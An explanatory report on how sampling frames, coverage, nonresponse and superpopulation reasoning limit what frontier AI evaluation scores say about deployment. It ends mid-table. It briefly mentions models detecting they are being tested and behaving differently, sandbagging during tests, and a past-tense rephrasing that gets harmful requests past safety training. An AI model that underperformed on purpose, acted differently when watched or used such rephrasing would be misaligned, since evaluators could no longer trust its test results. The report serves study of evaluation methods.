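# Which population a frontier AI evaluation describes: sampling frames, external validity and deployment

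## What an evaluation result is a claim about

An AI evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model can do, how it behaves or what effects it has. This report concerns evaluations of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable in existence. The most familiar kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring rule, such as a few hundred programming problems. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help people do, things that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Much of this testing happens before deployment, the step at which a developer makes the model available to real users.

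Readers of an evaluation score seldom care about the particular tasks behind it. They want to know what will happen in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which assesses evidence published before December 2025, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. In one study it cites, an AI agent produced working code that still needed a lot of human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In another, medical models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Companies and governments still rely partly on such tests when deciding on releases.

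Some of the gap between evaluation results and behaviour in deployment comes from faulty tests. Models may have trained on the benchmark's questions, or may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Even a flawless test would leave a gap if its tasks, people and conditions differed from those of deployment. Survey statisticians have terms for this mismatch, which are easiest to learn from a survey example.

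### A household survey

The US unemployment rate comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey*. The rate for a given month is one of the survey's estimands, the exact quantities it sets out to estimate. The target population, the full set of units the claim is about, is the country's civilian noninstitutional population aged 16 and over, and each unit is a person.

The survey reaches these people through their addresses. A sampling frame is the list or procedure that determines which units could be selected. The survey's frame is mainly the Master Address File, the Census Bureau's permanent list of living quarters. The sample is the part of the frame that interviewers approach. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Redesign of the Sample for the Current Population Survey*, the sample contains about 60,000 eligible housing units.

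The survey selects its 60,000 homes at random in two stages, first choosing counties or groups of counties, then addresses within them. Suppose a group of counties has a 1 in 10 chance of selection and each household inside it then has a 1 in 300 chance. The household's inclusion probability, its overall chance of entering the sample, is 1/10 × 1/300 = 1/3,000, so each sampled household represents 3,000. A sample is a probability sample when every unit in the frame has a known, nonzero inclusion probability. This property lets statisticians generalize from 60,000 homes to a country without judging which homes look typical. The sample size also depends on the intended claim, since the statisticians want to be able to detect a change of 0.3 percentage points in the unemployment rate from one month to the next, at the 90 percent confidence level.

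The survey excludes prisons and nursing homes because they are institutions, and the unemployment rate is not meant to describe the people in them. College dormitories are not institutions and fall within the survey's scope, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics dropped them from the sample in late 2017 for reasons of cost and operations, so their addresses can no longer be selected. Such mismatches between frame and target population produce coverage error, the subject of the next section.

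The University of Michigan's guidelines for multi-country surveys begin with a precise definition of the target population, because without one the participating countries may collect data on different populations and then compare the results as if the populations were the same.

### The same terms in an AI evaluation

A few AI researchers now use these terms. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) treats two existing datasets as complete populations and tests how well small samples estimate their known averages. One dataset contains benchmark questions used to score phi-4, a Microsoft language model. The other, PRISM, is a collection of chatbot responses rated by the people who received them, and it stands in for a deployed system's traffic.

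| | Household survey | Benchmark | Rated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | a person, reached through an address | a question | a response |
| Target population | US civilian noninstitutional population, 16 and over | 9,324 questions from five benchmarks | 68,371 responses to 1,500 participants |
| Sampling frame | mainly the Master Address File | the same 9,324 questions | the same 68,371 responses |
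| Sample | about 60,000 eligible housing units | 10% of the questions | 10% of the responses |
| Estimand | unemployment rate in a given month | phi-4's accuracy on each type of task | mean satisfaction for each pairing of conversation type and model |

In the two AI columns, unlike the survey's, the frame and the population are the same. That is legitimate for a study of statistical methods, but for a reader who wants to know about deployment, the estimate describes only those 9,324 questions.

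*IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing enterprise AI systems, states this limit unusually clearly. Its reported score covers every task in a locked bank, so it has no sampling error. For inferences beyond the bank, the protocol treats the tasks as draws from the process that generated them. It explicitly makes no claim about enterprise tasks in the world, because its designers built that process.

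*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations Using an Estimands Framework* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) argues that evaluations too often stop at computing a benchmark score. It adapts a framework from clinical trials and specifies an estimand by four choices: the metric, the population, the way of acquiring data (including how to handle missing or inconsistent labels) and the way of aggregating the results. Each choice can change the result. For example, counting refusals as wrong answers gives a different accuracy from dropping them. *What Is Your Estimand?*, which covers quantitative research in general, adds that researchers should state the target in terms that exist outside any statistical model. Release decisions rarely depend on accuracy on a particular file, even though that quantity is precisely defined.

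Standard measurement theory offers little help in choosing a population. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a framework from political science with four levels: a broad concept, such as text that demeans social groups; an explicit definition of it; instruments, such as annotation guidelines, that apply the definition; and the resulting measurements. None of these levels specifies which outputs to measure. Wallach and colleagues explain that social scientists could often leave this out because they were measuring a concept in an already specified dataset. Evaluators of generative AI usually have to create the dataset, so they must first choose a population and a sampling design, and these choices determine what the measurements mean.

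Their appendix uses demeaning text as an example. "The outputs of the system" might mean all possible outputs, the outputs of typical use, or the outputs people get when they try to provoke the system. An evaluator who wants to know what a typical user will encounter needs outputs from typical use, while a team building mitigations may learn more from adversarial use. To sample typical use, the evaluator can draw a random subset of outputs from one period, provided that use is not dramatically different at other times.

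A system that nobody has deployed has no outputs from real use. Replaying the inputs that users gave to an older system does not solve this problem, because what people type depends on the answer they have just received. Evaluators can simulate users, but Wallach and colleagues warn that this needs careful validation. So before a release, the population of most interest does not yet exist, unlike the population that an unemployment survey samples.

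### Tasks, configurations, users, settings and time

An AI evaluation samples tasks, as a household survey samples people, and usually treats everything else about the test as background. But each result also comes from one configuration of the model and particular users (or none), in one setting and at one time. All of these vary in deployment, and an evaluation can sample one of them well and the others not at all.

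*Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from the Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. If the questions are a random draw from a much larger pool, the score of 86% has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points. With 50,000 questions, the margin would shrink to 0.3 points. In both cases, the margin applies only to further questions of the same kind. As the chapter points out, larger item pools and better estimators do not strengthen the inference to other task formats or to deployment conditions.

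Configuration covers the model version, its instructions, its tools, any further training and the computing power it may use for an answer. A benchmark can miss the effects of changing the configuration. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. A company that tested the original model and released the warm one would have good evidence only about the original.

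A dataset can contain many responses from far fewer users. The 68,371 responses in PRISM came from 1,500 participants, about 46 each, and using a larger share of those responses would add no new participants. When an evaluation does recruit people, as an uplift study must, its setting often differs from deployment as well. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists convenience samples, short artificial tasks and rapidly changing AI systems among the threats to such trials. It advises stating the population, task, organisational context and AI implementation for which a finding should hold, and reading a single study as evidence about one specific configuration.

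Evaluators cannot sample from future deployment. The developer may update the model, and users may find new ways to use it. Any forecast based on an evaluation therefore assumes that the model and its uses will stay much the same, which the test data cannot establish.

Mismatches on these dimensions can accumulate when a conclusion rests on several studies. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, considers a common chain of reasoning: a model scores well on a benchmark, a product built on it should therefore do professional work, human reviewers will catch its errors, and so an organisation authorises its use. Reynolds argues that one step supports the next only if the object, population, conditions, outcome and period match, or if separate evidence accounts for the difference. Using the same term for both steps can hide a mismatch. A benchmark and a law firm may both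 involve "legal tasks", but the benchmark may supply the relevant text while the firm's lawyers have to find it. Vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because of how they were built, but a later preregistered evaluation measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. A later section covers the theory of external validity, which concerns whether a result holds for other units, people, settings, systems or times.

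### Existence, rates and ruling out

How much sampling an evaluation needs depends on the kind of claim that someone wants to make with it.

"The model can do X" is an existence claim, so one verified success establishes it, and that success need not be typical. For example, researchers have shown that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get it past a model's safety training. The sensible way to find such a case is purposive selection, in which evaluators use judgement to choose units that suit the question, without known inclusion probabilities. The case must still belong to the target population. If the claim is about what members of the public can obtain, a success with the safeguards switched off does not count. A correct answer memorised in training shows only that the model can reproduce that answer.

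"The model does X in 2% of uses" is a rate claim, which needs far more evidence than a claim that the model can do X. The rate's denominator is the deployment distribution, the mix of users, requests and settings that a released model encounters over a stated period. The evaluator must know how likely each part of that mix was to enter the sample, or be able to correct for how the sample was drawn. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks, and Impacts* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of stereotyping in a conversational search engine. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately search for failures, can show that the system produces stereotypes, but the rate in that sample would be far higher than the rate in typical use.

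Suppose that 1,000 out of a million conversations come from people trying to provoke the system into producing a stereotype, and that 30% of these contain one, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is (300 + 999) / 1,000,000, or about 0.13%. An evaluator who sampled only the 1,000 provoking conversations would report 30%, more than 200 times the overall rate.

A failure rate also depends on the unit being counted, so "2% of uses" is ambiguous without a definition of "use". If every conversation has ten turns and 2% of turns contain a failure, then between 2% and 20% of conversations contain at least one, depending on how the failures cluster.

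The claim "No user will get X from the model" covers every unit in the target population, including rare and future ones, so a sample without X cannot establish it. If one conversation in 20,000 yields X, a random sample of 10,000 conversations will miss it about 60% of the time, but ten million conversations would contain about 500 cases. Bengio and colleagues likewise note that when red-teaming finds no risk, this does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the testers had limited access or resources.

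Evaluators who want to rule out a behaviour tend to deliberately choose the conditions most favourable to it, rather than representative ones. They use skilled testers and strong elicitation, which is work on prompts, tools, computing power or fine-tuning to bring out a model's full capability. They argue that if the behaviour does not occur under these conditions, it will not occur under less favourable ones. This is reasonable, but it assumes that no real user will do better than the testers and that the model was not performing below its ability during the test. Researchers have observed such underperformance in experiments and call it sandbagging.

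In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This means the developers lacked sufficient evidence to claim that no novice would benefit. It is not a finding that the models do help novices, though people sometimes read it that way, and it gives no rate. It is compatible with a model that would help many novices and with one that would help none.

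## How a sampling frame limits what a sample can show

A random sample contains no evidence about units outside its sampling frame, so applying the result to them requires some other reason to think they are similar. English (2026) writes in *Why Strong Sample Frames Are Essential for Quality Survey Data* that a complete list is rarely possible, because households move, databases age, and separate records are hard to link. English writes from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago that keeps a national database of addresses for its own studies.

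### Errors in the frame

Undercoverage occurs when the frame omits units in the target population, such as a new house missing from an address list. An evaluation that samples only typed requests has the same problem if people also speak to the AI product.

Overcoverage occurs when the frame contains units that do not belong to the target population, such as a demolished house or, in a log of user requests, the developer's own automated tests. Discarding these units only reduces the sample size, but any that the evaluator cannot recognise count towards the result.

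Duplicate entries in a sampling frame give some units extra chances of selection. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, including 100 heavy users with two accounts each. The list of accounts has 1,100 entries, and 200 of these (18%) belong to heavy users, who are only 10% of the people. An evaluator who knows how many accounts each sampled user has can correct for this by halving the weight of anyone with two.

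Undercoverage is harder to correct, because nothing in the sample comes from the missing units. Simple algebra gives its effect on an average. Let W be the share of the target population that the frame misses, C the mean outcome of the covered units and U the mean outcome of the uncovered ones. The target mean is a weighted average of the two:

target mean = (1 − W) × C + W × U

If the frame has no other errors, its mean is C. Subtracting the target mean from C gives the coverage identity:

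frame mean − target mean = W × (C − U)

The coverage error is the uncovered share multiplied by the covered mean minus the uncovered mean. Suppose a frame covers 80% of an AI model's uses, and the model fails in 1% of those uses and 6% of the rest. The true failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. The frame's rate is 1%, an error of 0.2 × (1% − 6%) = −1 percentage point.

Sample size does not appear in the identity. A random sample of 10,000 covered uses would give an estimate of about 1% with a 95% margin of error of 0.2 points, and a sample of a million would shrink the margin to 0.02 points. Both intervals exclude the true rate of 2%. If the evaluator knows that the frame misses 20% of uses but knows nothing else about them, the evaluator can conclude only that the overall failure rate is between 0.8% (if none of the missing uses fail) and 20.8% (if all of them do).

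The same sampling frame can be good enough for one estimate and useless for another. A small gap in coverage can matter a great deal when failures are rare. If a frame covers 98% of uses, and the model fails in 0.1% of those but in 20% of the remaining 2%, the true failure rate is about 0.5%, five times the rate within the frame. But a frame that misses 40% of uses gives the right average failure rate if the model fails as often in the missing uses as in the rest.

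### Random and purposive selection

Even with a complete frame, researchers must choose which units to study. The International Statistical Institute accepted both random and purposive selection in 1925, according to Ken Brewer's history of survey sampling. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued that the two methods did not deserve equal confidence.

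The paper's main example comes from Italy, where the original sheets of the 1921 census were due to be destroyed and the statisticians Gini and Galvani had to choose a sample of about 15% to keep. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample's averages on seven characteristics, including the birth rate, would match the national averages. The sample matched the country satisfactorily on those seven averages but often poorly on other characteristics. Frequency distributions matched even less well, including those of the seven characteristics used to choose the districts.

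Neyman traced the problem to the assumption that the variable used to match districts, such as birth rate, has a particular relationship across districts with the variable being estimated, such as average income. Gini and Galvani's estimator was reliable only if that relationship was a straight line, and the full Italian data showed that it was far from straight. Someone with only the sample could not have checked this, because testing the assumption takes the kind of extensive enquiry that sampling is supposed to avoid. Under random selection, a statistician can calculate how often an estimate will miss by a given amount without assuming anything about such relationships.

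The Italian sample also consisted of a few very large units. Neyman compared this to staking £100 on a single bet. For a survey of Polish workers, he advised dividing the country into 113 strata (groups of similar areas) and drawing small districts at random within each, for a total of 1,621 out of 123,383.

A benchmark designer who matches the mix of topics in a task set to the mix in real use faces much the same problem as Gini and Galvani. The task set may still differ from real use in the length of requests, the quality of attached files and the persistence of users, and the match on topics is no evidence about any of these.

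### Known, nonzero inclusion probabilities

Random selection does not require every unit to have the same chance. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave a general method for samples in which the chances differ. Their estimator divides each sampled unit's value by its inclusion probability and adds up the results:

estimated total = sum, over the sampled units, of value ÷ inclusion probability

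Dividing the total by the population size gives an estimate of the mean.

Suppose an automatic filter has flagged 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations in a company's log. Reviewers read a random 1,000 flagged conversations and a random 1,000 unflagged ones, and find 200 failures among the flagged and 10 among the unflagged. The failure rate in the sample is 210 out of 2,000, or 10.5%. But a flagged conversation had a 1 in 10 chance of selection and an unflagged one had a 1 in 90 chance, so each flagged failure stands for 10 and each unflagged failure for 90. The estimated total in the log is 200 × 10 + 10 × 90 = 2,900 failures, a rate of 2.9%.

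A unit with value y and inclusion probability π contributes y/π to the estimate when it enters the sample and nothing otherwise. Because it enters with probability π, its average contribution over repeated samples is π × y/π = y. Adding these averages over all units gives the true total, so the estimator is unbiased.

A unit with an inclusion probability of zero never enters the sample, so its average contribution to the estimate is zero instead of its value y. Reweighting the other units is not guaranteed to correct for the omission. Undercoverage causes this problem because every unit outside the frame has an inclusion probability of zero.

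The evaluator also has to know the selection probabilities to divide by them. The reviewers in the example knew them because they controlled the selection. When a company's reviewers read whatever users have complained about, nobody knows how likely a given failure was to reach them. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* uses the Horvitz–Thompson estimator to evaluate AI systems, and warns that complaints, flags and reviewers' attention often determine which real conversations get a human grade.

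An unbiased estimator is correct on average over repeated samples, but any single estimate can still be some way off. This variation comes mainly from units with small inclusion probabilities. In the example, three more failures among the sampled unflagged conversations would have added 270 to the estimated total.

### Nonresponse and the *Literary Digest* poll

Even when a frame is complete and selection is random, data can be missing because some of the selected people do not answer, which is called nonresponse. Equivalents in AI evaluations include runs that time out and users who decline to share a conversation. A unit's chance of providing data is its chance of selection multiplied by its chance of responding if selected, and the surveyor controls only the chance of selection.

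The best-known polling failure involved both a poor frame and nonresponse. The *Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine, had correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election since 1920. In 1936 it mailed about ten million ballots, taking most of the names from telephone directories and car registrations and the rest from sources such as voter rolls and club membership lists. Nearly 2.4 million people replied, about 24%. The magazine predicted that the Republican, Alf Landon, would win 54% of the vote and President Franklin Roosevelt 41%, but Roosevelt won with 61%.

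George Gallup, a rival pollster who had predicted the right winner, blamed the sampling frame, because people with telephones and cars during the Depression were richer than average and more likely to vote Republican. Textbooks still repeat this explanation. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested it with a May 1937 survey by Gallup's organisation, in which interviewers asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it.

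After adjusting the survey to match known totals, Lusinchi estimated that about 54% of car and telephone owners had voted for Roosevelt. Among everyone on the *Digest*'s mailing list, Roosevelt's estimated share of the two-party vote was 56.6%. He won 62.5% of that vote in the election but only 42.9% in the poll, an error of 19.6 points. By these estimates, the mailing list accounts for 5.9 points of the error (62.5 − 56.6) and nonresponse for 13.7 (56.6 − 42.9).

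The coverage identity also applies to nonresponse if we treat respondents as the covered units and nonrespondents as the uncovered ones. About 76.2% of the people on the list did not reply. An estimated 60.9% of these nonrespondents favoured Roosevelt, compared with 42.9% of respondents, so the error from nonresponse is 0.762 × (42.9 − 60.9) = −13.7 points.

The data behind this split are weak. Gallup's interviewers filled quotas instead of drawing people at random. Of those who remembered receiving a ballot, 64% said they had returned it, but the true figure was 24%. Lusinchi also had to assume that the correction factors for respondents applied to nonrespondents. An earlier analysis of the same survey, by Peverill Squire in 1988, attributed more of the error to the mailing list (11 points) than to nonresponse (7 points).

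Other evidence suggests that nonresponse was the main cause of the *Digest*'s error. In three cities the *Digest* had polled between a third and all of the registered voters, and its editors said the results there were the same as in the rest of the country. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, interviews with a random sample from the magazine's telephone list found that Landon's supporters had been twice as likely as Roosevelt's to return their ballots. Squire and Lusinchi agree that the *Digest* would have correctly predicted Roosevelt's win if everyone on its list had replied, though it would still have underestimated his share of the vote.

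Nonresponse has since become normal. Response rates in the Pew Research Center's typical telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012, according to a webinar by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2023). An estimate can still be accurate if the people who answer resemble those who do not. But the theory of probability sampling assumes full coverage and full response, and Brick (2014) asks whether a survey that falls far short of both is still a probability sample.

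### How much a large dataset is worth

Undercoverage and nonresponse do damage in the same way, by making a unit's presence in the data depend on its outcome. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity that measures this dependence for any dataset, however it came about:

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the dataset, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. The third term, ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the population between the outcome and an indicator that equals 1 for units in the dataset and 0 for the rest. The identity is exact and needs no assumption about how the units were chosen, but it does require accurate recorded outcomes.

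The coverage identity is the same equation with "in the dataset" replaced by "in the frame". In the AI model example, f is 0.8, σ is 0.14 and ρ is about −0.143. The error is therefore −0.143 × 0.5 × 0.14 = −0.01, the same one percentage point found earlier. A simple random sample of 196 uses would have a standard error of that size, even though the dataset contains 80% of all uses.

Random selection works well because it keeps ρ extremely small. The correlation averages zero over repeated samples, and its typical size is about 1/√N, where N is the population size. For a population of 100 million, that is 0.0001. When people decide for themselves whether to take part, the correlation is unlikely to be that small by chance.

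Setting the error of a self-selected dataset equal to the typical error of a simple random sample gives its effective sample size:

effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

If a sample covers 1% of the population and the correlation between being included and the value measured is 0.005, the effective sample size is (0.01/0.99) × 40,000, or about 400. In a population of 100 million, that sample has a million units and is about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

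A small difference in response rates can produce a correlation of 0.005. Suppose two candidates are tied, and 1.05% of one candidate's supporters answer a poll but only 0.95% of the other's do. The poll then shows 52.5% to 47.5%, an error of 2.5 points, which is the standard error of a random poll of 400 people. Meng used a large online survey to estimate a correlation of about this size for Donald Trump's voters in 2016. At that level, 2.3 million responses would have been about as accurate as a random sample of 400, although the usual formula would have given a margin of error below 0.1 points. The *Digest*'s error of 19.6 points was far worse, about what a random sample of six voters would be expected to give.

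As data accumulate, the confidence interval narrows but the bias stays the same. In Meng's words, "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Researchers can't calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because everyone in it has an indicator of 1 and a correlation needs some zeros. An election reveals the population mean, so pollsters can then calculate ρ and use it as a guide to the next election.

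*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* reproduces the effect with PRISM, a collection of chatbot responses rated by their users. The simulation selected rejected responses about twice as often as others, then analysed them as if they were a random sample. The bias persisted as the number of ratings grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. With 5% of the responses in the sample, the correlation was only 0.029.

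A large administrative dataset can still be more accurate than a small survey. Meng compares a 1% random sample in which 60% of people respond with a self-reported dataset covering 80% of the population. The large dataset has the smaller error unless its correlation between being included and the quantity measured is more than about 26 times the survey's. If it covers half of the population, the threshold falls to about 13. A company that holds most of its own users' conversations may therefore be better off using all of them, but it needs some idea of how the missing ones differ.

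### What "representative" means

Researchers often defend a sample by calling it representative. According to *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations*, the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer presented a "representative method" in 1894, in which the sample was meant to be a miniature of the population. Gallup and his fellow pollster Elmo Roper had the same aim for their polls. But a sample can match the population in some respects and not in others, as Gini and Galvani found.

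Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. He called a method representative if the statistician can attach a confidence interval to every possible sample and, whatever the population is like, those intervals are wrong no more often than a stated limit. A particular random sample can still be lopsided by chance, and the statistician knows how often this will happen but not whether it happened in that sample.

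The older usage survives alongside this one. In 1995 the survey statistician Leslie Kish was still complaining that "representation" had no precise meaning. Research Live's *AAPOR sounds note of caution over non-probability online panels* reports that an AAPOR task force advised against using the word "representative" for samples from online panels whose members sign themselves up.

A developer who describes a benchmark as "representative of real use" might mean that its topics match those of real requests, or that its tasks are a random sample from a log of real requests. Only the random sample supports a confidence interval for performance on the whole log without any assumption about how topics relate to performance.

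### Inference without random selection

Many statisticians reply that inference can also rest on a model rather than on random selection. In design-based inference, the approach described so far, each unit's outcome is a fixed number and only the selection is random. Model-based inference treats the outcomes themselves as random draws from some process (a superpopulation, discussed in the next section) and uses the observed units to predict the unobserved ones.

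A statistical model can sometimes correct for undercoverage. In the earlier example, the frame covers 80% of uses and gives a failure rate of 1% when the true rate is 2%. Suppose that short conversations fail 0.5% of the time and long ones 10.5%, and that long conversations make up 5% of the covered uses but 55% of the uncovered ones. An evaluator who has only the covered data, but knows that 15% of all conversations are long, can calculate the correct overall rate as 0.85 × 0.5% + 0.15 × 10.5% = 2%. This calculation assumes that long conversations fail equally often inside and outside the frame. If the uncovered ones fail more often, the estimate will be too low, and the evaluator will not be able to detect the error from the covered data.

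The *Digest* poll shows how such an assumption can fail. In a textbook exercise from Runestone Academy, students reweight the ballots to match the 1932 election result. Roosevelt's share rises from 42.9% to 49.7%, still far below the 62.5% he received. The method assumes that, among people who voted the same way in 1932, respondents and nonrespondents split their 1936 votes in the same proportions. The remaining gap suggests that they did not, or that respondents misreported their 1932 votes.

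Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013), in *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling*, accept that samples without random selection can support statistical inference if the model used for the inference makes appropriate assumptions. They want researchers to state those assumptions and examine how violating them would affect each key estimate, because a model that works for one quantity may fail for another. Such samples have often done well in election polling, where a few background variables may be enough to correct a handful of related estimates. The evidence is less clear for surveys that measure many different things. Probability samples have a practical advantage in these surveys because the same design works for every measure.

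Baker and colleagues point out that all surveys, including those that use probability samples, rely on some modelling assumptions, and that one with a 9% response rate relies on them heavily. They quote Kish, who wrote in 1965 that "Probability sampling for randomization is not a dogma, but a strategy" and observed that astronomy, physics and chemistry made great advances without it. Researchers in those sciences judged that what they studied was already mixed well enough in nature. That judgement is harder to make about people who choose whether to answer a poll or which conversations to report.

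## Benchmark questions as a sample from a larger set

A benchmark score can describe the questions in the benchmark or a larger set of questions like them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call these two estimands benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

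Generalized accuracy is a model's accuracy on a superpopulation, a hypothetical larger set of questions from which the evaluator treats the benchmark questions as random draws. Nobody has a list of the questions in this larger set. The share of benchmark questions the model answers correctly is the usual estimate of both generalized accuracy and accuracy on the benchmark itself, but the uncertainty differs between the two.

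### Two intervals for one score

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions. Suppose a model attempts each question once and gets 80% right. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or 2.8 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 5.6 points. The interval for the model's accuracy on the larger set of questions that the benchmark samples runs from 74.4% to 85.6%.

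This margin is too wide for benchmark accuracy. The 198 questions are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency, since it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Suppose the model always gets 60% of the questions right and has an even chance on each of the others, which averages to 80%. The variance of a single answer's score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Of this, 0.10 comes from chance within questions (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5) and 0.06 from differences between questions. More attempts at each question shrink only the 0.10:

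| Attempts per question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.4 points | ±5.6 points |
| 10 | ±1.4 points | ±3.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±3.4 points |

With enough attempts, the evaluator knows benchmark accuracy exactly. The remaining 3.4 points of uncertainty in generalized accuracy come from which questions the benchmark happens to include, and only adding more questions can reduce them.

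Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider.

The split between variance across questions and variance across repeated attempts at the same question also differs by task. One group of the tested models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. Their repeated attempts at the same question were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but their accuracy varied more between questions. To better estimate generalized accuracy, an evaluator would gain relatively more from new questions on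 the table task and from repeated attempts on the logic task.

### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues also analyse the results with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form, it gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = model's ability − question's difficulty

The difficulties are random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve. Generalized accuracy is the model's average chance of success over that whole distribution, including difficulties that no benchmark question has.

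When its assumptions fit the data, this method gives estimates similar to the simple average, with narrower intervals. It also estimates the difficulty of each question. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. Either people and models find different questions hard, or some of the labels are wrong.

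In return, the evaluator has to assume that the difficulties follow the chosen distribution and that a question's difficulty accounts for what the answers to it have in common. The evaluator can partly check these assumptions against the data, but cannot tell from the data whether questions outside the benchmark have the same distribution of difficulties.

### The same problem in psychology

Suppose an experimenter shows 20 nouns and 20 verbs to a group of people, who read the nouns faster. A test that accounts only for differences between people can show that new participants would probably also read those nouns faster than those verbs. It does not show that people read nouns in general faster than verbs, because these 20 nouns may happen to be easy. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark used the term "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" for the mistake of analysing the words in a study as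 if they were the only ones of interest, then drawing a conclusion about language in general.

*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found in simulations that tests accounting for only one source of variation, either the people or the words, could in extreme cases produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem with the pictures or sounds they present. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most of them would object to a study comparing five people with five others, yet many make much the same comparison between small sets of stimuli.

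Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that language materials have to be a sample, because there are too many possible words and sentences to list. The same is true of the questions someone could ask an AI model.

### Error bars for AI evaluations

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this reasoning to language models. Miller, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, supposes that an evaluation's questions come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" superpopulation. The standard error of the score then follows from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed:

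variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within questions) ÷ number of questions

The formula requires independent questions, but many benchmarks contain groups of related ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once, so the questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which treat the passages as the independent draws and add a term for how strongly scores within a passage are correlated. In tests with Anthropic models, this raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34, which means the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which presents 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

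When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference between their scores on each question. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so part of the luck in question selection cancels out. Even so, small benchmarks can detect only large differences. In Miller's example with 198 questions, a real difference must be at least 13.2 points to have an 80% chance of being detected with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,000 questions, even with no randomness in the answers.

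The central limit theorem gives a poor approximation for small samples. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model with a true accuracy of 86% would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, find that confidence intervals based on the theorem are adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions but usually far too narrow for small, specialised ones. They advise against using these intervals with fewer than a few hundred questions.

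### Judges and prompts

In the 1970s the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory, which treats a test score as one of many that the same procedure could have produced with other questions, other raters or on other occasions. The researcher varies these factors in a study, estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each, and uses these estimates to calculate how precise a different design would be.

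Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts the theory to AI evaluations under the name "total evaluation error". One application uses AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which funded the research. Three AI models acted as judges and rated the safety of 141 responses. Messing then divided up the variance of the average safety rating:

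| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Overall differences between judges | 43.8% |
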